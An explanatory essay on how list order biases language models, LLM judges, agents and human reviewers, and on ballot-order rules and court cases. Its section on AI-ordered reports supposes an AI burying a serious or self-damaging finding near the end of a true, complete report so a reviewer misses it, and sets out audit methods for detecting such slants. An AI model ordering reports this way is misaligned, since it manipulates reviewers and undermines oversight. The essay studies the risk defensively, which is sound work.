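Longer prompts alone do not explain the loss of accuracy. Adding about 7,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 1.5 points on the document task and lowered it by 8.5 points on the diagnosis task. Differences in attention do not explain the drift toward early options either. A model's attention weights show roughly how much it draws on each part of the prompt, so they are the nearest equivalent to eye-tracking. On lists of 80, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly and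 Phi-4-mini gave more to later options, yet both mostly chose early ones.

Another experiment suggests that early options have an advantage because later ones rarely displace them. Lin and colleagues took lists without the right answer, found the wrong option that the model rated highest, and inserted the right answer at different places. The later they inserted it, the more often the model kept its original wrong choice. The model behaves like Rubinstein and Salant's chooser with a current favourite, but the experiment does not show how the model arrives at its choice.

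Lin and colleagues also found that one strong commercial model became less accurate as lists got longer. Their detailed evidence on position comes from small models, so it is a poor guide to how much position would affect a frontier model's choices.

### What the first slot is worth to a hotel

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) measured position bias in dollars in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* They gave each of 12 models 3,024 sets of five imaginary hotels and asked it to recommend one hotel from each set to a traveller. They randomly assigned each hotel's price, guest rating, number of reviews, other features and place in the list.

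Averaged over all the models, the hotel in first place was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be recommended than the one in second place and 3.7 points more likely than the one in fifth. If order had no effect, each of the five places would get 20% of the recommendations. These differences put first place at about 22% and fifth at just under 19%.

To convert this into money, Baig and colleagues compared it with the effect of price. Raising the price from $129 to $249 a night reduced a hotel's chance of being recommended by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar. First place had an average advantage of 2.93 points over the other four, so its value was

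2.93 / 0.25 = about $11.70 a night

with a 95% range from $8.60 to $14.90. By the same method, raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 was worth $126. The dollar value of first place cannot be compared directly with Ursu's $2.64 for people using Expedia, because the lists and the calculations were different.

A hotel's gain from being listed first depends mainly on which model the traveller uses. Order had little effect on most models, but with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, first place gave a hotel an advantage of about 26 points. If all 12 models count equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for roughly three quarters of the average effect, and the other 11 have an average advantage of less than one point, worth about $3 a night. The 12 included recent commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, as well as older and much smaller ones.

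Asking the models for their reasons would not have revealed the bias. Each recommendation came with a short explanation, but no model mentioned the hotel's place in the list in more than 0.7% of its explanations.

The hotels were short text descriptions without photographs or written reviews, and each model answered once, without follow-up questions. Two of the researchers work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company, which also supplied the computing. The company has an interest in how chatbots choose hotels, though it would not obviously gain from either a large or a small position effect.

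### Which record an agent opens first

Models also work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. A customer service agent may have to look through a customer's purchases before it can process a refund. Li, Ning and Kong tested the effect of reversing such lists. They used 40 simulated shop and airline tasks in which the agent could usefully inspect either the first or the last record, and showed it each list in both the original and reversed order.

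Without further instructions, the agents usually opened the record at the top. With the shop's lists in their original order, gpt-5.6-luna opened the record originally listed first before the one originally listed last in 96.7% of runs, compared with 0% when the list was reversed. The table shows how far this share fell for each model.

| Model | Fall in the shop tasks (points) | Fall in the airline tasks (points) |
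|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 81.7 | 98.3 |

All three models date from 2026, so large position effects are not limited to old or very small models. But when a plan in the prompt named the record to inspect first, the agents nearly always followed it, in either list order.

These drops are much larger than the effects in the hotel audit, probably because the agents had no other reason to start with one record rather than the other. The hotels, by contrast, differed in price and rating.

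Opening the top record first does no harm if the agent then reads the others. The experiment stopped once the agent opened a record, so it does not show whether reversing the list worsened the results. In a separate experiment with complete tasks, telling agents where to start made no clear difference to their success in the shop and airline tasks, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out an important effect. Order is most likely to matter when an agent, like a satisficing voter, acts on the first record that seems to fit.

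### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, then combine thousands of these verdicts into a ranking of those models. The ranking can be wrong if the judge favours the answer listed first.

Some language models used as judges have an extreme preference for one position. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts when it saw the same pairs of answers in both orders. It was almost useless as a judge because its verdicts contained almost no information about quality.

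The OSCAR method separates a judge's preference for a place from its ability to recognise a better answer. Its central equation, leaving out two further terms, is

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ × (quality of first answer − quality of second answer) + β

where γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β its preference for first place. The omitted terms allow for judges that favour longer answers or answers from their own family of models. The method estimates γ and β for each judge together with the quality scores, so it needs a record of which answer the judge saw first.

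Correcting for position bias changed the top-ranked model on MT-Bench, a well-known set of test questions, from claude-v1 to GPT-4, matching the votes of human judges. Both models are old, so the result doesn't show which current model is best, but it does show that position bias can decide first place in the kind of ranking that gets published. Across four sets of verdicts, the correction also reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts by 14 to 23%.

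### Asking in both orders

A simpler remedy is to ask the judge about each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and average the verdicts, so that neither answer gains from its position. If the judge always picks the first answer, each answer wins once and the pair counts as a tie.

Averaging removes the unfair advantage but not all the damage. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time, and a second judge is equally sensitive to quality but picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. By the equation above, the second judge's verdicts would be as follows.

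| Judge | Picks the better answer when it comes first | Picks it when it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Biased towards first place | 96% | 23% | 60% |

The better answer still wins on average, but by a much smaller margin, so the biased judge would need roughly three times as many pairs to identify it with the same confidence.

Liu and colleagues show that averaging makes such a judge look less sensitive than it is. For answers of nearly equal quality,

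apparent sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

where D is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second when both are equally good. For the biased judge in the table, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is only 36% of the true figure. In real verdicts, averaging left the apparent sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout at 54% of the corrected value. A developer who discards judges that seem insensitive might therefore discard one that recognises quality well but has a strong preference for first place. On three of the four sets of verdicts, the correction changed which three judges ranked lowest.

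Averaging also requires more runs. Asking about two answers in both orders doubles the number of questions. Five hotels have 120 possible orders. Rotation needs only five of them, but each hotel then keeps almost the same neighbours, as candidates do on California's ballots. A full rotation of 160 options would take 160 runs.

Lin and colleagues combined Llama-3.1-8B's choices over several random shuffles of the same list, which raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners worked about equally well. Step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy, but did little to reduce the drift towards options near the front of the list.

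Another approach is position-invariant ranking, in which the order of the input cannot affect the result. The simplest version gives the model one option at a time, asks for a score and sorts the options by score. The model sees each option alone, so no option has a position in a list. Ranking 160 hotels this way takes 160 short prompts and no shuffling. However, the model never compares two options directly, and it may give many of them the same score. The sorting program must then break ties at random, because breaking them by the original order would bring back the position effect.

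### The same kind of list for models and people

Few experiments have given models and people similar lists. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs. They ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small ones.

In the test of position effects, each model had to pick four songs to consider from a list of 48 titles. It did this 1,440 times, each time with a different description of an imaginary listener and a new random order of titles. If position made no difference, each place in the list would get about 120 of a model's picks. Most models' picks were close to even, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for the top. The people in the original experiment, who also saw a randomly ordered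 list, favoured early places far more strongly.

Hashemi and colleagues think people find 48 songs too many to consider, which fits the cognitive-cost model. However, the people listened to recordings and decided how many to try, while the models read titles and lyrics and had to pick exactly four. The comparison is good evidence that a model can choose fairly evenly from a long list, but because the tasks differed, it cannot show how much less biased models are than people in general.

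The evenly spread picks also seem to conflict with the drift towards the front that Lin and colleagues found, possibly because the song task had no right answer. Each imaginary listener had favourite kinds of music, so a model could match titles to tastes instead of searching for one correct option. The two studies also used mostly different models.

A model that chooses evenly from a random list may still follow a ranking. In another part of the experiment, the models saw how many times earlier runs had recommended each song. In one version the titles were in random order, and in the other the most recommended songs came first and the prompt said so. In 12 of the 13 models, putting the popular songs first moved the recommendations further from the model's independent choices than random order did. The top position may have made those songs more prominent, or the models may have treated the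 ranking as a sign of quality. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least recommended songs first to test whether the models follow popularity or position.

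## When an AI puts the list in order for a person

An AI system can influence a decision that it leaves entirely to a person. Suppose it writes a report for a reviewer who has limited time and may stop before the end. The order then affects which parts she is likely to miss. A rule against false statements and omissions does not restrict the order, so the AI could change her decision with a report that is both true and complete.

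A heading that states the order can partly close this gap. If the report is headed "most serious first", putting a serious finding near the end, after minor ones, makes the heading false. Without a heading, readers may still expect the top items to matter most, as Fong and colleagues' shoppers learned to do, but the report contains no claim about the order that could be false.

### One serious finding among forty

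Suppose an AI system checks a company's software before release and reports 40 findings. One is a serious flaw that would let outsiders download customer records, and the other 39 are minor. The reviewer starts at the top, and after each finding there is a 95% chance that she reads the next one. Her chance of reading the finding at place k is

0.95^(k−1)

She has a 0.90 chance of reading the serious finding if it is third on the list and a 0.17 chance if it is 35th. On average, she reads about 17 of the 40 items.

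Adding reviewers helps less if they all get the same list. If the serious finding is at place 35, each of three reviewers has a 17% chance of reading it, and the chance that at least one of them does is 44%. If each reviewer gets the findings in her own random order, she has a 44% chance of reading the serious one, and the chance that at least one of the three does is 82%. If all three share a single random order, the chance that at least one reads it is 73%. Most of the improvement comes from moving the finding away from place 35, and the rest comes from giving the reviewers different lists.

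These figures assume that the reviewers stop independently. If all three have the same bad list and stop at the same place because a meeting ends, they find the flaw 17% of the time, no more often than one reviewer would. Reviewers who can see each other's comments may also all follow whatever the first one noticed. Hashemi and colleagues warn that when AI agents influence one another, even a small position bias could tip the whole group towards whatever was near the top early on.

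Random order works less well than the AI's ranking when that ranking is good. The table shows the chance that at least one of three reviewers reads the serious finding.

| Lists the three reviewers get | AI puts the finding at place 3 | AI puts the finding at place 35 |
|---|---|---|
| All get the AI's order | 99.9% | 44% |
| One gets the AI's order, two get separate random orders | 97% | 74% |
| All get separate random orders | 82% | 82% |

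Compared with using the AI's order, giving each reviewer a separate random order loses 18 points if the AI's order is good and gains 38 if it is bad. If the AI always puts the serious finding at either place 3 or place 35, three reviewers do better with its order than with separate random orders only when it puts the finding at place 3 more than 68% of the time. For a single reviewer, the threshold is 36%.

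But an AI's average record can be misleading. A system would easily pass both thresholds if it ordered the findings well in 99 reports but, in the hundredth, put the one finding that would stop a release near the end.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed 95% chance of reading on. At 99%, three reviewers who share the bad order find the flaw 98% of the time, but at 90% they find it only 8% of the time.

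### How far reviewers read

Some professional reviewers stop before the end of a list. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, studied how human resources staff at a large European company shortlisted applicants. The staff aimed to spend about a minute on each applicant and looked mainly for people who met the basic requirements. They sometimes went through only some of the applications. They chose the order themselves from the options in their hiring software, such as sorting by surname.

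People may not be able to read every item on a very long list. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which recruiters received thousands of applications and had to use some kind of shortcut. Recruiters who saw the results of an AI-run interview could focus on the candidates who had passed it. The others might have relied on a score for each résumé. In either case, an automatic rating could direct recruiters' attention even if they made every decision themselves.

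Alvarez and colleagues simulated a recruiter who has to pick six of 120 applicants. She either reads all the applications and takes the best six, or stops once she has found six who meet a minimum standard. When the order is random, stopping early usually gives her weaker applicants, though the difference shrinks if the standard is so strict that few people meet it. When many applicants are good, she may never reach the best one.

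An order that reflects quality removes most of this loss. With a correlation of 0.5 between position and quality, a recruiter who stops early does nearly as well as one who reads everything, and with a perfect order the two pick the same people. The quality of the ranking therefore matters most to reviewers who stop early.

### What a good order saves

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool that sorts CVs on a Dutch platform for academic jobs. A hiring committee uploads the CVs and marks a few as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool suggests an order for reading the pile. The committee still makes every decision. The audit measured reading depth, defined here as the share of the ranked pile that a reviewer must read to find 95% of the relevant CVs.

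| Order of the CVs | Share of the pile read to find 95% of the relevant ones |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 47.5% |
| The tool's order after training on marked CVs | 49% |
| The tool's order before any marks | 63% |
| Arbitrary | 95% |

Half of the 300 CVs were relevant, so even a perfect order would require reading almost half the pile. When only 10% were relevant, the tool's order reduced the reading to 16% of the pile, still about 1.6 times the minimum possible.

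The saving may be smaller with real applicants, whose CVs are probably harder to sort. A language model wrote all 300 CVs and gave stronger candidates longer ones, so sorting by length alone put the 75 best candidates at the top. Mohammadi and colleagues then generated new CVs of similar length. The trained tool still needed only 48% of the pile, but counting mentions of the conferences and journals named in the job advert worked about as well.

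The 49% also leaves out the reading needed to train the tool. In simulations that counted this reading, committees that marked 120 randomly chosen CVs read 69% of the pile in total, compared with 65% if they marked none. Marking fewer than 120 could save some reading. The tool had a button that suggested which CV to mark next, and the button originally picked the CVs whose relevance was hardest for the tool to predict. Most of these were irrelevant, and following the suggestions for 120 CVs raised the total to 82%. Mohammadi and colleagues changed the button after this finding. Mohammadi and Sparla work for the platform, but they reported several results that count against their tool.

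The audit reveals little about the harm from a bad order, partly because reading depth is a poor measure of it. To find 95% of the relevant CVs, a committee would have to read 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order and only slightly more, about 98%, if someone reversed the tool's order. But a committee that stopped halfway would have seen at least 95% of the relevant CVs in the tool's order, about half in an arbitrary order and at most 5% in the reversed one. No committee took part in the audit, so it can't show whether people would follow the suggested order, stop early or notice that something was wrong.

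One alternative is to keep the ranking but show how uncertain it is. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype for recruiters with a main table of ranked candidates and a second table of people whose rank is especially uncertain. Recruiters can choose how many people the second table shows. This could help them notice a good applicant whom the system ranked low because it had little information, but not one whom it ranked low with unjustified confidence.

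### People choosing from AI-sorted lists

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people choose films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150 items. Some people saw the items in random order. Others saw them in an order chosen by ChatGPT, which was either general or based on information about the person. Everyone could browse the whole catalogue and picked 10 to 15 items.

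The order made little difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were. The only significant difference was a small one in unusualness, between the random and personalised orders. When ChatGPT made the choices itself without personal information, it picked much more popular items than people did. Letting people make the final choice therefore seems to have protected them from at least this shift towards popular items.

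However, these measures could miss a large position effect. Suppose ChatGPT lists one little-known thriller first and another fortieth, and everyone chooses the one at the top. If the two swapped places, everyone might choose the other, but their choices would be just as unusual and varied. Matz and colleagues do not report whether people chose items near the top more often, so their results don't show whether ChatGPT's order affected which items people picked.

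*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) describes a large simulation of online hiring with data from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The researchers compared ordinary rankings with ones that moved candidates from underrepresented groups higher. People generally selected these candidates more often when they were ranked higher, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. An algorithm's ranking can therefore influence whom people hire, at least in a simulation, though employers' own preferences can limit that influence.

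Neither experiment tested a reviewer checking an AI's findings. Someone looking for a film can be happy with any of several choices, so missing the one listed fortieth does little harm. Missing a serious flaw does more harm, because the reviewer has no substitute for it. However, she may be less likely to miss it, because she knows that a flaw could be anywhere in the list and may read further than a film viewer would. We therefore cannot estimate from these experiments how often she would miss it.

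### Where a slant could come from

Language models rank some kinds of option high even when the user hasn't asked about them. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 100 requests for advice about investments, university courses, careers and business ideas. Each answer was a list of five recommendations, strongest first. Artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in 75% of the lists, and its average rank when it appeared was 1.23, so it was usually first. It appeared in nearly every list of courses or business ideas, 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

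These figures do not show that the rankings were wrong, because nobody knows how often a good adviser would put AI first, so Trabelsi and colleagues call the result prominence rather than bias. Their stronger evidence comes from salary estimates. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for jobs involving AI and by 3.5% for similar jobs that did not. Changing only the job title to one involving AI raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas the real difference in pay between matched jobs was 2.7%. Models that overestimate the rewards of AI work may well rank AI careers too high. The study did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

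The order in which an AI receives the options can also bias its ranking. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) and *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) both report that position bias affects the rankings models write as well as the single options they pick. If an employer's database supplies applicants alphabetically, some of that order may remain in a ranking meant to reflect merit.

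Training data can also carry an old order into a new system, as in the loops at Amazon and Thumbtack. In hiring, records of what recruiters clicked on or whom they contacted mix a candidate's qualifications with the recruiter's preferences and how visible the candidate was, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026).

Incentives may also slant the order. A company that runs a shopping assistant might earn a commission from some sellers and adjust the ranking to favour them. A slant could also develop unintentionally. If developers train a code-reviewing model on users' ratings, and users give better ratings to reports that begin with easy fixes, the model could learn to put difficult problems last.

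An AI system could also deliberately place a finding low on the list because the reviewer is less likely to read it there. A slanted list is weak evidence of this, since an inherited bias or an incentive could produce the same list. The pro-AI rankings, for example, could reflect enthusiasm for AI in the models' training data.

Changing the conditions can help separate these explanations. If the slant disappears when developers shuffle the input, the input order probably caused it. If it follows whichever seller pays the commission, an incentive is more likely. To show intent, developers would need evidence that the placement depends on what the system expects the reviewer to do. For instance, a finding that is damaging to the system or its developer might stay near the bottom however they shuffle the input, but move up when they tell the system that the reviewer will read every item. Even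 then, the system might have an innocent reason to arrange a report differently for a thorough reader, such as grouping findings by topic. A fair test would compare the damaging finding with equally serious ones that aren't damaging to either.

### Detecting a slant

People may not notice a bad order even when they are looking for problems. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine's results. For the query "Tylenol", a painkiller, the researchers moved an irrelevant biography from 17th place into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. The participants saw only five results and knew they were there to audit the search engine. They initially accepted the ranking as genuine, and questioned the biography only after the organisers had prompted them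 several times to look more closely.

The workshops were small and had no comparison group, so they cannot show how often people would miss such a change. But the added words gave participants a visible clue. An AI that only moves a true finding from position 3 to position 35 leaves no odd wording to notice, and a reviewer who stops at position 20 never sees the finding.

Even a random order favours whatever is at the top that time, so auditors have no neutral order to compare an AI's order with. They need to test instead whether the AI's order is systematically worse than another order would be.

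Randomly swapping neighbouring findings can help with this, as it does with search results. An auditor could then see whether reviewers take some lower-ranked findings more seriously than the ones above them when each appears in the same position.

Reading a random sample also works, because the AI's order cannot affect which findings the auditor sees. If a 40-item report has one serious finding near the bottom and an auditor reads five findings chosen at random, she has a one in eight chance of seeing it. Over 20 such reports, she has a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the serious findings, after reading 100 of 800 findings. Sampling is therefore good for catching a repeated slant but will probably miss one that occurs in a single report.

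*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) presents a test that needs only the order of the list, each item's group and the later outcomes. If people are ranked by predicted performance, those in one position should on average do at least as well as those in the next position down, whichever groups they belong to. If people from one group regularly do better than people from another group who are ranked just above them, swapping them would improve the ranking.

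Researchers tested an algorithm that LinkedIn used to decide which members to notify about a job. For each of about 193,000 jobs, they ranked up to 11 people by the algorithm's score. The outcome combined whether a person applied and whether a recruiter then paid attention to the application. When a man and a woman were ranked next to each other, the man had the better outcome on average, whichever of them was ranked higher. When the woman was higher, this held at all ten ranks tested, and the difference was statistically significant at eight of them. The algorithm was therefore ranking men too low for its goal. Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score, which confirmed this. LinkedIn has since retired that version.

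A similar test could check an AI that reviews code written partly by people and partly by itself. An engineer would read some of its reports in full and rate the severity of every finding from 0 to 10. She would then look at neighbouring pairs in which a problem in human code is listed just above one in the AI's own code. If the upper problems average 4 and the lower ones 6, the AI is placing problems in its own code too low.

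The test needs an adjustment if the outcome itself depends on place. Suppose the engineer uses the share of problems that the team fixed instead of her own ratings. Roth and colleagues' condition for an unbiased order then becomes

average outcome in the higher place − (1 + γ) × average outcome in the lower place ≥ 0

where 1 + γ is the factor by which moving up to the higher place raises the outcome. Suppose the team fixed 20% of the upper problems and 18% of the lower ones, so the order looks right. If random swaps show that moving up one place makes a fix 1.25 times as likely, the lower problems would have had a rate of 22.5% in the higher place. The order is therefore slanted, and the original comparison hid it. Without an experiment to measure γ, the auditor would not know.

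The outcome test can miss a small bias, especially in a short list. If the severities of five findings are spread at random from 0 to 10, adjacent findings differ by about 1.7 points on average, so an AI that secretly takes half a point off every problem in its own code would rarely change their order. With 40 findings, the average difference is only about 0.24 points, and the same penalty would change the order often. The test also depends on a fair outcome, because a ranking that perfectly predicts recruiters' attention would pass even if that attention reflected prejudice.

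Outcome tests and random swaps both need many similar cases. They can show that an AI regularly ranks one kind of finding too low, but a single misplaced finding has almost no effect on an average. For a decision that happens once, such as whether to release a particular product, someone has to read the whole list to be sure of catching a misplaced finding.

### Reviewers who have to read everything

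A reviewer who reads all 40 findings cannot miss the serious one because of its position in the list. This is a strong reply to the argument about order, and Mohammadi and colleagues designed their tool with it in mind. The committee is supposed to read every CV, and the ranking only helps it reach the promising ones sooner. On this view, a bad ranking by an AI can at worst waste some of the committee's time.

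*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. The researchers asked experienced workers to imagine how a manager would rate AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupation. Each worker saw five answers and had to rate all of them. Only part of the data came from lists in random order, but the researchers report that this did not meaningfully change their results. They were checking their estimates of what AI can do, not measuring how position affects a rating, and a list of five is much shorter than most piles of applications.

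Even a person who reads every item may judge items differently depending on their order. Alvarez and colleagues cite research in which college admissions officers rated the same applicant more favourably after weaker applicants than after stronger ones, and a study of homework marking in which alphabetical order gave some students an advantage over others whose work was equally good. An AI that chose the order could in principle use the contrast between neighbouring items, for example by placing a moderately serious finding immediately after a very alarming one.

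Fatigue is another problem. Alvarez and colleagues simulated recruiters whose judgments became less accurate with every application they read. When strong applicants were rare, a recruiter who read all 120 applications chose worse people than one who stopped after finding six who met a reasonably high standard, because the tired recruiter misjudged some of the best applicants. A recruiter in the simulation could also meet a quota for an underrepresented group and still treat two equally good applicants differently, so checking the mix of people selected would not reveal the unequal treatment. Alvarez and colleagues chose the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, and they chose a severe one. By the last application, the typical error was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

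## Rules and methods meant to neutralise order

American parties once printed their own ballots, so voters did not choose from a common list. Between 1887 and 1900, states switched to the "Australian ballot", an official ballot listing all qualified candidates. They then needed a rule for whose name came first.

The states never settled on one rule for ballot order. The Eleventh Circuit's *Nancy Carola Jacobsen v. Florida Secretary of State* (2020), a federal appeals ruling, lists the rules in force that year. Alabama used alphabetical order, Arkansas drew lots, and Kentucky rotated names from one congressional district to the next. About a dozen states, including Florida, ordered parties by their results in the last election for governor or another state office. Minnesota put the major party with the fewest votes first, and Delaware always put the Democrats first.

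### What each rule does to a close race

Suppose A would beat B by 50.5% to 49.5% if order had no influence, and being listed first takes two points from the other candidate. A wins by 52.5 to 47.5 if listed first on every ballot, but B wins by 51.5 to 48.5 if B is first. If a single statewide draw sets the order, B therefore wins half the time. If officials instead rotate the names so that each candidate is first for half the voters, A gets the average of 52.5 and 48.5, which is 50.5. Being first is still worth two points in each half of the state, but the two effects cancel out.

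The differences are clearer if A and B run against each other repeatedly and voters never change their minds.

| Rule | Who wins |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | Whoever has the earlier surname, every time |
| Last winner first | Whoever won the first contest, every time |
| Last loser first | A and B in turn |
| One statewide draw | Each about half the time |
| Rotation over equal halves | A, every time |

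Listing the last winner first on the ballot creates the same kind of feedback loop as a search engine that learns from raw clicks. A party with 49% support could keep winning as long as it was listed first, and its opponent would need more than 52% to beat it.

The Eleventh Circuit objected that exactly equal rotation is impossible, because officials can't know in advance how many people will vote in each area. In the example, this matters little. If s is the share of votes cast on ballots that list A first, then

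A's share of the vote = 48.5 + 4s

and B wins only if s is below 0.375. The judges' other point, that officials don't know where the least interested voters live, is more serious. If first place moves three points in the half where B is on top and only one point where A is, A gets the average of 51.5 and 47.5, and loses. Rotating over many small areas instead of two halves makes such a mismatch less likely.

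Rotation also leaves most candidates with the same neighbours. Paul Herrnson, an expert witness in the Florida case, testified about voters who accidentally mark the name above or below the one they want. If four candidates rotate in the order A, B, C, D, then A is next to B on three quarters of the ballots and never next to C. If A is popular, B and D will pick up stray votes meant for A, and C will get none.

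### How to draw the letters

An honestly run lottery for ballot order can still give candidates unequal chances of being listed first. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, describes a method in which the state draws one letter and starts the ordinary alphabet there. If the letter is W, the order runs W, X, Y, Z, A, B and so on. The guide's sample candidates are Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. Tawa comes first if the draw produces any of eight letters (M to T), while Williams comes first with only three (U to W).

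North Carolina also decides at random whether to reverse the alphabet. This makes candidates' chances of being listed first more even, because a candidate with a long alphabetical gap before her name often has a shorter one after it.

| Candidate | Chance of first place, random starting letter | With random reversal as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 23% | 19% |
| Garcia | 15% | 17% |
| Li | 19% | 25% |
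| Tawa | 31% | 21% |
| Williams | 12% | 17% |

A fully shuffled alphabet, as in California, gives each of five candidates a 20% chance of being listed first. The Center for Civic Design prefers one statewide alphabet over separate draws for each contest because it makes ballots easier to proofread and audit. It recommends a bingo cage or lottery machine over a computer program because observers can see how the draw works. It also advises officials to publish the result only after candidates can no longer enter the race.

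### Printing, counting and confusion

Rotation requires officials to lay out, proofread and print more versions of the ballot, and the counting software must match each position to the right name on every version. A matching error could give one candidate's votes to another. In the Florida case, election officials testified that a fixed order helped them avoid layout errors across 67 counties and more than 6,000 precincts. A voting machine supplier's representative did not know whether the company's machines could rotate the two main parties, and said the necessary steps could take up to a year. In West Virginia, however, both sides agreed that the existing voting systems could handle either rotation or a random order.

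States also argue that voters find their candidates faster when the parties appear in the same order in every contest. The wrong-party votes in North Carolina's judicial elections support this argument, but only for contests without party labels.

A state could rotate the order of the parties between precincts and still keep it consistent on each ballot. One precinct's ballot could list Democrats first in every contest, and the next precinct's could list Republicans first. However, neighbours with different ballots might be puzzled, and a sample ballot in a newspaper could show the wrong order for half its readers.

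### The case that started California's lottery

Two candidates for the Santa Monica city council sued over a rule that listed incumbents first on the ballot, then everyone else in alphabetical order. The April 1973 election had four seats to fill, and after a four-day trial the judge found that the first four places on the ballot were an advantage. In *Gould v. Grubb* (1975), the Supreme Court of California upheld that finding and struck down both parts of the rule.

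The city complained that the expert witnesses had never studied Santa Monica's own elections. The experts replied that they couldn't have learned much from those elections, because the city had always used a fixed order. They had instead looked for places that rotated the order. The judges saw no reason to think that Santa Monica's voters differed from those in the studies.

The Supreme Court of California applied its strictest test, which required the city to show that the rule was necessary for a compelling purpose. The city said that most voters want to vote for or against the incumbent and need to find the name quickly. The judges answered that the ballot could print "incumbent" beside the incumbent's name. Alphabetical order also helps people find names, but sample ballots could provide much of that help without permanently favouring people with surnames early in the alphabet.

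They called rotation "the most equitable system" but didn't require it, because a lottery at least gives every candidate the same chance of the best place. California can therefore still use a draw without rotation in some contests.

The evidence in 1975 was weaker than the ruling suggests. Ho and Imai note that one of the main studies, by William James Scott, covered ten races and attributed at least five points to first place, without a margin of error. The Secretary of State has often repeated that figure since. Later research using the lottery found a smaller gain in nonpartisan local races, so the court was right about the kind of election it was considering, but Scott's figure was probably too high.

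### Florida and West Virginia

A Florida law from 1951, when Democrats dominated the state, lists the party that won the last governor's race first in every partisan contest. The rule favoured Democrats for decades, but Republicans have been first at every general election since 2000. In 2018 three voters and six organisations that support the Democrats sued. Jon Krosnick, whose estimate for George W. Bush had been disputed by Ho and Imai, testified that first place was worth about five percentage points in Florida. The state's expert, Michael Barber, rejected his method, but the trial judge accepted the estimate and blocked the law.

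In West Virginia, the party whose presidential candidate last carried the state is listed first on the ballot. In a lawsuit over this rule, Krosnick estimated that being listed first adds 2.94 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, so swapping two candidates would change the margin between them by 5.88 points. The opposing expert, Jason MacDonald, estimated the effect at 1.606 points. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Nelson v. Warner* (2021), Krosnick counted 105 races since 1960 in which reversing the order would have changed the winner. With MacDonald's estimate, the count was 64. Both counts apply an average effect to every race, so they can't show which results depended on order.

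Judge Robert Chambers sided with the Democrats. He had been the Democratic speaker of the state's House of Delegates when the law passed in 1991, the West Virginia Record reported.

Both states won on appeal, but the two courts disagreed about almost everything else.

| Question | Eleventh Circuit (Florida) | Fourth Circuit (West Virginia) |
|---|---|---|
| Could these plaintiffs sue? | No | Yes, because one was a candidate |
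| Can federal courts judge ballot order? | No, it is a political question | Yes |
| Is the law constitutional? | Not decided | Yes |

The Eleventh Circuit held that a voter suffers no legal injury when her candidate loses, and that the plaintiffs had sued the wrong official, since county supervisors rather than the Secretary of State arrange the names. It also considered several possible fair orders: the two main parties could share first place equally, every party could have an equal turn, or a party with 20% of registered voters could lead on 20% of the ballots. The majority thought that the Constitution favours none of these over the others and provides no standard for deciding when an advantage is too large.

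The trial judge took a more modest position and would have accepted rotation or any rule that ignored party, including alphabetical order, which California's court had rejected. The Florida plaintiffs objected to an advantage for a party and the California plaintiffs to an advantage for particular candidates, so the two rulings protect different people. In October 2020 the appeals court declined to rehear the Florida case. Ballot Access News' *Eleventh Circuit Won't Rehear Florida Democratic Party Lawsuit on Ballot Order* called the court's view of political questions sharply at odds with 50 years of federal decisions.

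The Fourth Circuit accepted Krosnick's figure but called the burden on voters modest, because everyone could vote, every candidate was on the ballot, and either party could win first place on the ballot by carrying the state in the next presidential election. It found the state's interests in quick voting and less confusion sufficient, even if another rule would have served them equally well. Judge James Wynn, dissenting, argued that the majority had come close to treating any order effect as modest, whatever its size, and asked whether it would say the same of a 15-point advantage. The trial court dismissed the case in October 2021 (McGinnis 2025, *Nelson v. Warner*).

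Neither appeals court had to decide how large the effect was. That matters because both of Krosnick's estimates are well above the average gain for major-party candidates in Californian general elections, which was close to zero. Researchers also have little to compare when the rules are fixed. Under West Virginia's 1991 law, the party listed first has changed only once, at a time when the state was becoming more Republican.

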